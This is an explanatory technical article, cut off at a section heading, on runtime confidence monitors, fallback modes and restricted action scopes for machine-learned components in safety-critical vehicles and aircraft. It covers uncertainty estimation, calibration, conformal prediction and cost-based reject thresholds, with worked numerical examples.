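# Confidence-triggered fallback and restricted action scopes for AI components in safety-critical systems

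## What are fallback modes and restricted action scopes?

Fallback modes and restricted action scopes are two protections that engineers build around machine-learned software when its mistakes could hurt someone. A fallback mode is a safer way of operating, such as slowing to a stop or running a simpler program, that the machine switches to when the learned software seems unreliable. A restricted action scope is a fixed range of permitted actions, and the machine takes no action outside it, whatever the learned software outputs. Both protections work at runtime, for example while a car is driving or an aircraft is flying.

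Fallback modes and restricted action scopes are used here in safety-critical systems, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines as systems whose failure would kill people, damage property or do other unacceptable harm, for instance to the environment. Examples include passenger aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear power plants. A learned component is a part of such a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. The brakes, the wheel sensors and much of the software around that network are conventionally engineered. Designers often can't leave the network out, because nobody has another good way to find pedestrians in a colour image of a busy street.

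### Why testing beforehand falls short

Engineers can test many parts of a car thoroughly in a laboratory. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the curtain airbag as an example. The airbag's operating conditions are well defined, so a manufacturer can test it at a range of temperatures and in different types of impact before selling it.

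A pedestrian detector has no such list of conditions. Engineers train a network on examples because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. As a result, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out, the limits within which the network works are hard to define, and there are too many possible images to check them all. More training data helps, but *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that any finite training set is incomplete, so a network may make unforeseen errors on any new input.

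Serious failures are also rare, and it takes a great deal of driving to count rare events. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a fatality. The probability of completing n such miles in a row is Rⁿ, and the test is long enough once Rⁿ has dropped to 5%. For a confidence level C this gives

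n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lies below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years with the same fleet.

Fleets have grown a lot since then. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver. By the company's count, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is substantial evidence about injuries but much thinner evidence about deaths. It also arrived only after the cars were in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before release. The evidence is also limited to particular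 places. Quartz (2026) notes that, in an earlier batch of 220 million miles, the vehicles drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. But a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over those miles. If crashes occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none over the same distance, so the absence of such crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence that the fleet is less prone to them. Civil aviation works to a far stricter target of around one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

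The remaining difficulty is that a network's errors can be hard to detect from its output. When a conventional part breaks, there is often a detectable sign, such as a missing signal or an abnormal voltage. A network that misses a pedestrian outputs "no pedestrian" just as it would on an empty road, and its confidence score may be just as high. Ferreira and colleagues list this overconfidence among the main reasons that checks before deployment are often insufficient and that a system needs some way to tolerate faults during operation.

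### Two protections around one network

A car might have a forward-facing camera and a learned network that outputs when, and how hard, to brake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes autonomous systems as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and this braking system fits that pattern. The camera records an image, and the network turns it into an output, for example that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the car should brake firmly. A monitor then examines the image, the activity inside the network or the output, and computes a confidence score, a number representing how far the car can rely on that output. If the score is above a threshold, the car brakes according to the network's output. If it is below, the car uses its fallback, which might be to slow down gently and alert the driver.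 The cycle repeats with each new image.

That is a confidence trigger. It addresses whether the network is trustworthy now, and the answer can change from one image to the next.

The action scope does not depend on any such judgement. The car's designers might allow the network to request braking and nothing else, so that it can never accelerate or steer. They might also cap the braking force at high speed, to give the driver behind a chance to react. A separate piece of software enforces these limits on every command. If the network malfunctions and requests full acceleration, the command goes no further, even if the confidence score is excellent. "Sandboxed" has this meaning for a physical system: confined to a predefined set of actions, with the enforcement outside the component. (In ordinary computing the word usually refers to isolating a program from the rest of the machine.)

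A fixed scope restricts the network's actions but offers little protection against its omissions. For example, the scope has to permit not braking, so a network that misses a pedestrian can cause a collision without leaving its scope. Designers can reduce this risk by setting a low speed limit or by making the permitted actions depend on the situation. The second option requires them to work out the recoverable set, which is the set of situations from which a backup controller can still keep the car safe.

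Engineers put enforcement outside the component so that the enforcement's correctness does not depend on how the component works. Hobbs and colleagues, who call this family of methods run time assurance, observe that verifying the protective part does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work whenever the main controller changes. They also warn that run time assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. Their opening example involves no learned component. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert, without needing any information about why the pilot was not responding.

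A monitor's intervention also has to override the AI component's output. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated driving, describes a test in which animals cross the road ahead. A monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the system followed the driving network's plan because it had a higher score. The car braked later and still hit the animals.

### The conditions a system was built for

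Every safety claim about the braking car holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its ODD, so the detector is not guaranteed to read it correctly.

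Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in operation and the data its developers used for training and calibration. A standard example is a network trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't. In this case, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same.

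A distribution shift can occur while a car is still inside its ODD. For example, a manufacturer may approve a car for use by day and night but train its network mostly on daytime images. At night, the car is inside its ODD, but the network's inputs differ from most of its training data. A check on the ODD alone, using the clock, the map and the weather report, would not detect this shift.

### Unusual, wrong and dangerous

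A monitor may be designed to detect an unusual input, a wrong output or a dangerous situation. Much of the confusion about confidence triggers comes from assuming that a method that detects one of these also detects the others.

In the braking car, an unusual input, a wrong output and a dangerous situation can each occur without the other two. On the first snowy morning of the winter, the camera image is unlike anything in the training data, but the road is empty and the network correctly reports no pedestrian. On a clear afternoon, the image is ordinary but the network misses a woman on the far pavement. She is walking away from the road, so nobody is at risk. Later that afternoon, a child runs out between two parked cars. The training data contains thousands of similar scenes, and the network identifies the child correctly and with high confidence. The situation is still dangerous because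 the car may be too close to stop.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data, deals with the first of these, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for the second. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how good a stand-in it is. They combined each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images. Some of these images showed objects the network had no category for, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some were altered on purpose to cause errors. Since the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one. They then counted how many of the network's errors it would catch.

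The detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because networks also misclassify ordinary images. This held even for pictures of unfamiliar objects, where the detector should do best, and the results were worse for distorted and deliberately altered pictures. The detector also rejected correct outputs. On one collection, a moderate increase in brightness lowered the network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct outputs for every wrong one. The tests used small pictures of everyday objects and house numbers, and the researchers chose the mixture of ordinary and unusual images, so the percentages don't carry over to a road. The difference between an unusual image and a wrong output still matters there, and because of it Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

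For many components, designers need to define what counts as wrong. A network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian will never be exactly right, and an error of half a metre may not matter at 40 metres. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) frames the problem as "how bad is too bad" and proposes basing the answer on the controller's design. Designers specify how large an error the controller can tolerate, then build a monitor that predicts when the error will exceed that bound.

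A confidence score doesn't directly measure danger, which depends on speed, distance and what other people do. In *AutoAgent0*, a monitor that measured the driving network's uncertainty never triggered during an encounter with crossing animals. In another encounter, the car hit a pedestrian in the lane under uncertainty monitoring, while a monitor based on safe-distance rules prevented the collision. Two selected scenes can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a confidence score can fail to flag an obvious hazard.

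### Intervening too seldom and too often

A monitor that intervenes too rarely leaves people exposed to the component's errors. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" to detect when they cannot see properly and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

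A late alert matters here as much as a missing one, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second. When the agency took the investigation further in July 2026, it sent the company NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asked for the time from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

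Intervening at the slightest doubt would cause frequent false alarms. Suppose the braking network produces ten outputs a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the monitor wrongly rejects just one in 10,000. The car would then enter its fallback unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Engineers can require the alarm to persist over several images before the car reacts, but this also delays the reaction when the alarm is real.

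Doing without the network's judgement has a similar drawback. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency braking system that uses a simple laser sensor and stops for anything in its path. The laser cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. A car that stopped for both would be of little use on a street. A car can also behave safely at each moment and still fail to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated highway driving in which researchers inserted faulty route-level commands. Conventional safety monitors did not detect these faults, because such commands can be safe to carry out at the time they are given.

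Guérin and colleagues describe the trade-off as one between safety, which missed errors reduce, and availability, the system's readiness to do its job, which false alarms reduce. In a moving vehicle, false alarms can also reduce safety, because an unnecessary intervention can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a shadow puts the people in the car behind at risk, and one that stops in a live lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

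## How is the confidence of a learned component estimated?

The quality of a monitor's confidence score limits how well it can balance missed errors against false alarms. Engineers can compute this score from the network's output, its internal activity, the camera image or a comparison of several networks. Some train a second network to predict the first one's errors. These methods differ in how much computation they need while the car is driving and in the errors they tend to miss.

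### Noise and ignorance

An output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. On a dark, wet night, a distant shape might be a pedestrian or a post, and the image may not contain enough detail to tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If the training images included nobody on horseback, the network may fail on a rider even in clear daylight. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't restore detail the camera didn't record.

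The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π. The model has no data outside that range, and its predictions there go wrong. A useful uncertainty estimate grows as the input moves away from the training range.

A better camera or a second sensor helps with noise, but gaps in learning require more training data or keeping the car out of conditions it has not learned.

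### Scores from the network's output

The cheapest scores come from numbers that the network computes anyway. A classification network first produces one raw number, called a logit, for each category it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits are 4 for "clear road", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist". Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of "clear road" is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94. Many monitors use this largest value, called the maximum softmax probability, directly as the confidence score.

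The score responds mainly to aleatoric uncertainty. If the training data contains many blurry shapes, some labelled as pedestrians and some as posts, the network learns to divide the probability between the two. The score is less reliable for unfamiliar inputs because the softmax values must add up to 1, so the network has to divide the probability among the categories it knows even when the image shows none of them. *Igeood* (2022) calls the score a natural baseline because networks tend to give unfamiliar inputs lower values, but it adds that the values are usually "spiky", with most of the probability on one category. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warned that the raw probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own.

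Part of the problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 7 and 6 give the same 0.94 as logits of 4, 1 and 0. The overall size of the logits also carries information, because training tends to produce larger ones for familiar inputs. The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The energy is −4.07 for the smaller logits and −10.07 for the larger ones, and a lower energy suggests a more familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with an unfamiliar one from a collection of house numbers. Their softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. For a familiar input, the largest logit is high and the energy is low, so the two partly cancel and the softmax score loses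 much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Computing the energy takes almost no extra time, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that it has no settings to tune. But it still comes from the same logits, so a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus may produce a large "pedestrian" logit and therefore a reassuringly low energy. The energy is also not a probability, so an engineer can't read −7 as a particular chance of error.

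### Calibration

Softmax values look like probabilities, but they are only useful as probabilities if they are calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows: among all outputs with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. With a limited number of test images, researchers approximate this by sorting outputs into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

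ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here is an example with 100 outputs and three bins.

| Confidence range | Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.115. The top bin matters most for a car because the car would act on those outputs. From the stated confidence, an engineer would expect 3 errors among those 60 outputs, but there are 12. Since an average can hide a large gap in one bin, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

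"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) found that networks had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. On small images in 100 categories, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. One likely reason is that the training objective rewards a network for assigning a high probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve on this objective only by becoming more confident. Late in one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's predicted probabilities got worse.

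Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence without changing the network. Engineers divide all its logits by one positive constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing the T that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled data kept out of training. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "clear road" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's chosen category and its accuracy don't change. The method adds one division per logit at runtime.

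Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. However, its single constant can't correct a network that is overconfident on night images and underconfident on daytime ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration data and later inputs come from the same distribution.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without showing which outputs to reject. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time and a monitor outputs 0.9 for every image. The monitor is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for correct and incorrect outputs.

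### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, each from a different random starting point. At runtime every network processes the same image, and the system averages their probabilities:

p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)

where M is the number of networks. The average alone doesn't reveal the cause of the uncertainty. Suppose the average probability of a pedestrian is 0.5. Every network may have output 0.5, which suggests an ambiguous image. Or half of them may have output 0.99 and the other half 0.01, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to classify such an image.

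Entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, can quantify both kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of their individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which measures disagreement between the networks, estimates the epistemic part. If every network outputs 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half output 0.99 and half output 0.01, the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits are aleatoric and the other 0.92 come from disagreement.

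This separation is the main advantage of ensembles. Their main drawback is that five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, which is a serious burden for a car that has to process ten images a second.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally stop using dropout after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on, run the same image through the network perhaps ten or twenty times, and measure how much the outputs vary. This saves memory, but the repeated runs still take time.

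Both methods fail when the networks, or the repeated runs, agree on a wrong answer. Five networks that learned from the same images have the same gaps in their training, and all of them may miss the rider on horseback. Valdenegro-Toro demonstrates the problem by training a network on handwritten digits and testing it with Monte Carlo dropout on pictures of clothing. The method gave very low uncertainty to some of the clothing pictures and high uncertainty to some ordinary digits.

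### Distance from the training data

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. Inside a network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers called features. To prepare a Mahalanobis monitor, engineers run the training images through the network, record the features h from one of its later layers, and compute the average feature list μ_c for each category c. They also compute the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The score for a new input is its squared distance from the nearest category average, adjusted for that normal variation:

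M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input 5 units from the average on the first feature gets a score of 25, whereas an input 5 units from the average on the second gets a score of only 1, because a difference of that size is ordinary for that feature.

The calculation is quick because the network has already produced the features, but it assumes that each category forms one roughly bell-shaped cluster. If daytime and night-time pedestrians form two clusters, their average falls in the gap between them, and an input in that gap gets an excellent score even though no training image was like it. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a more recent alternative that uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example. It doesn't assume a cluster shape, but the car has to store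 and search a collection of training features. Neither method helps when the network's features don't capture what is unusual about an image.

An autoencoder monitor works on the image itself and needs a separate network. One half of that network, the encoder e, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder d, rebuilds the image from the list. Engineers train it only on ordinary images. At runtime the monitor computes the reconstruction error:

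r(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

A large reconstruction error suggests that the image contains something the autoencoder has not learned to rebuild. Computing the error requires an extra network run for every image. The error can also mislead, because some images are easier to rebuild than others. Dense fog may produce a small error because it is smooth, while a busy but ordinary street may produce a large one.

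Feature distance and reconstruction error respond mostly to epistemic uncertainty. They help little with a dark shape that might be a post, because the training data may contain thousands of similar shapes.

An experiment on aircraft landing by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, shows how much the choice between monitoring the input and monitoring internal features matters. They trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on about 20% of the images. One monitor compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual range in the training data. Another recorded the range of the network's internal features during correct detections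 and rejected any output whose features fell outside that range.

On the ordinary test images, each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but the internal-feature monitor wrongly rejected only 6.6% of all images, compared with 15% for the image-property monitor. When the researchers added the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the internal-feature monitor caught errors on only 5% of them. Dario and colleagues suggest that such a monitor is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network it depends on. The image-property monitor rejected all of these images. It also rejected about 95% of images with heavy fog added, although the network was right on about 71% of them.

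Even with both monitors and a check on the aircraft's position combined, the system missed errors on 10.5% of the ordinary images and wrongly rejected another 31%. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for a safety-critical system. They deliberately used simple monitors, so better ones may perform well enough.

### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about how often the network will be wrong. Conformal prediction adds one by turning a single output into a range or set of possible answers, with a minimum probability, called coverage, that the true answer is inside.

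In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside some labelled data for calibration. Take a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, with 99 calibration images and a permitted error level α of 10%. For each image, the engineers compute a score, in this case the absolute difference between the true and the estimated distance. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

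⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 scores this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 1.8 metres. When the network later estimates a distance of 30 metres, the system reports a range from 28.2 to 31.8 metres.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Together, the new image's unknown score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores. If they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true distance lies within the reported range. The argument holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the range is then wider.

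The same method also works for classification. Engineers might use 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct label as the score. At runtime, the system keeps every label whose score is below the threshold, which takes a few comparisons. If both "pedestrian" and "clear road" remain, the car can treat the output as uncertain.

The 90% is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for each kind of input. If 90% of the images are from daytime and their ranges contain the true distance 95% of the time, the ranges for the remaining night images could contain it only 45% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent scores, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

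Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in a moving vehicle. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 99 frames from one drive hold much less information than 99 frames from separate drives. Calibrating a car by day and then using it at night also violates the assumption. Conformal prediction also doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In the distance example, the range is plus or minus 1.8 metres in both clear weather and fog, unless the engineers build another uncertainty estimate into the score.

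### From one output to the whole vehicle

A confidence score for one output doesn't predict whether a car will be safe a few seconds later. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tried to predict this directly from recent camera images. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars that steer by camera. "Safe" meant staying on the track for the racing car and staying in the right-hand lane for the physical cars.

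Some of the predictors estimated the chance of staying safe directly from the images. Others compressed the images, forecast the compressed images some steps ahead and then judged whether the forecast was safe. Yes-or-no predictions became unreliable over longer periods. One direct predictor for the racing car labelled 27% of unsafe outcomes as safe when looking 60 steps ahead, and 54% at 180 steps.

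Predicting a calibrated probability was easier, though the benefit of calibration varied. For the physical cars, calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a direct predictor from 0.18 to 0.06 at 60 steps, but that of another predictor only from 0.27 to 0.24 at 90 steps.

Mao and colleagues then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. They sorted the predictions into bins, repeatedly sampled at random from each bin, and measured the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that stayed safe. They used the conformal threshold of these gaps as the bin's error bound. With a target of 95%, the bounds contained the actual calibration errors 96% of the time for the racing car and the cart, and 98.5% for the physical cars. The average bound was about 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the physical cars.

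Suppose the racing car's predicted chance of staying safe is 80% and the bound is 9 points. Then between 71% and 89% of situations with similar predictions should turn out safe. This range isn't guaranteed for the particular bend the car is approaching. The theorem covers further samples from the same validation data, so the evidence for new drives comes from the test results. The bounds are fixed in advance, so an unfamiliar scene widens the range only if it moves the prediction into a bin with a larger bound.

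A different approach begins with a mathematical proof of safety and monitors whether the proof still applies. Engineers can sometimes prove that a vehicle with a neural-network controller will stay safe, but only under certain design assumptions. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work through the case of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to avoid obstacles. They list six assumptions:

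- The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- The error in its measured distance to an obstacle is within a set limit.
- The errors in its position and heading relative to the pipeline are within set limits.
- It does not miss obstacles.
- It does not report obstacles that aren't there.

The six assumptions don't all need to hold at every moment. The assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant while the vehicle is detecting an obstacle, and the assumptions about false detections and obstacle distance are irrelevant when it detects none. A monitor that always required all six would produce needlessly low confidence. Even a relevant assumption can fail without causing an accident, so the probability that the relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe.

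In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler version with two assumptions in 194 simulated runs. The vehicle approached the pipeline and had to turn sharply before it came within 10 metres. In about a third of the runs, a jammed fin limited the turn. One monitor estimated the probability that the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof, and the other the probability that its recent movements matched the model. The researchers calibrated each monitor separately and multiplied the two results, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.72.

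The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a monitor predicts safety. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen safe moment higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The product reached 0.821, a small gain over the better monitor alone at 0.796. The other monitor reached 0.659. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors did much better, at 0.917, but it needs data that separately developed monitors may not have.

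Multiplying the confidences is exact only if the assumptions hold or fail independently. In the example with 0.9 and 0.8, the true probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. If one cause, such as a strong current, tends to break both assumptions together, the product of 0.72 is too cautious. If one assumption tends to hold when the other fails, the product is too high, but by no more than 0.02 if both monitors are well calibrated. Poor calibration is the larger risk, and Ruchkin and colleagues show that errors in the vehicle model, the choice of assumptions and the monitors can add up in the final confidence.

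### Monitoring what the network has found

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik et al., 2026) presents a monitor for a network that estimates the positions of a runway's four corners in an image, from which an aircraft can work out its own position. The monitor checks whether the network's internal features include the runway structure on which the estimate depends. Input monitors check whether the image fits the expected operating conditions, and output monitors check whether the estimated corners are plausible or consistent, but an image can pass both checks even though the network has not picked up the features it needs.

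The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. Individually, these numbers have no obvious meaning, so the researchers used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns and describe each patch as a combination of at most eight of them. They then compared how often each pattern appeared in four sets of landing images, one from a flight simulator and three from satellite or aerial imagery. They classed the half of the patterns that appeared most evenly across the four sets as "contentful", reasoning that these patterns probably reflect runways rather than the look of a particular image source. The examples they inspected responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. Contentful patterns received about 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation.

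The runtime monitor checks which patterns are present and adds up the evidence that the network has found a runway. It treats the output as untrustworthy by default, and each pattern can only raise its confidence in the output. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it distinguished images with the runway from images without it with an AUC of 0.96. Of the selected patterns, 78% were contentful. If the monitor rejects an output, an engineer can see which patterns were missing, which a single distance score would not show.

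The test was fairly easy because the researchers made the unsuitable images by cropping out all four runway corners, which made the network's task impossible. Landing also requires the monitor to catch smaller errors when the runway is in view, since an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated aircraft position off by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean was 4.4 because some images produced much larger errors. The researchers did not measure how many of these larger errors the monitor would catch, or compare it with other monitors on the same images.

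The researchers trained a second version of the network from scratch. It placed 80% of its weight on contentful patterns, nearly the same share as the first, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels. Relying on the right kind of features was therefore not enough to make the network accurate.

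## How is the fallback threshold set, and how is a monitor judged?

Engineers turn a confidence score into a trigger by choosing a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with an unnecessary fallback.

### Weighing an error against a fallback

Let p be the probability that an output is correct, E the cost of acting on a wrong output and F the cost of using the fallback. Acting on a correct output costs nothing. At runtime nobody knows whether a particular output is wrong, so the comparison is between average costs. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average, and the fallback costs F. Acting is therefore cheaper when

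(1 − p) × E < F, or equivalently p > 1 − F/E.

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a fallback to the loss from an error. It comes from C. K. Chow's work on character-recognition machines that could leave a doubtful character unread. If an error has a loss of 100 and a fallback has a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/100, so the system should act only at 99% confidence or more. At 95% confidence, acting has an average loss of 5, compared with 1 for the fallback.

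The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold p is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of falling back, and therefore the threshold, depends on the input. Stopping on an empty side street might have a cost of 1, while stopping in a live motorway lane might have a cost of 20, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 80%.

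Chow's rule is optimal only if p is exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of such probabilities impossible in practice. If a stated confidence of 99% is accurate, 10 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and acting on all 1,000 gives a total loss of 1,000, the same as using the fallback every time. If 5% are wrong instead, the 50 errors give a loss of 5,000, so following the rule with a bad estimate of p adds 4,000 to the loss.

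*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work by Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong. They proposed separate thresholds for different categories. Separate thresholds also make sense in a car because a wrong "clear road" can kill someone, while a wrong "pedestrian" usually causes only needless braking.

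### Errors against answer rate

Engineers can also choose a threshold without trusting the stated probabilities. They run the network on labelled examples and try a range of thresholds. For each threshold, they measure the answer rate, which is the share of inputs the system acts on, and the error rate among those inputs. Plotting one against the other shows the trade-off a given monitor allows. The invented example below uses 1,000 images and the same costs as before.

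| Answer rate | Errors acted on | Error rate among outputs acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 18 | 2.0% | 1,900 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.3% | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 600 |

Of these thresholds, the one with a 70% answer rate gives the lowest total loss. Going down to 50% would send another 200 outputs to the fallback to prevent one error, which isn't worth it when the loss from an error is only 100 times the loss from a fallback. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general relationship, which Chow found in 1970: if the probabilities are exact, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 99% confidence, sending the next 100 outputs to the fallback removes about one error.

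### Why ranking matters more than calibration

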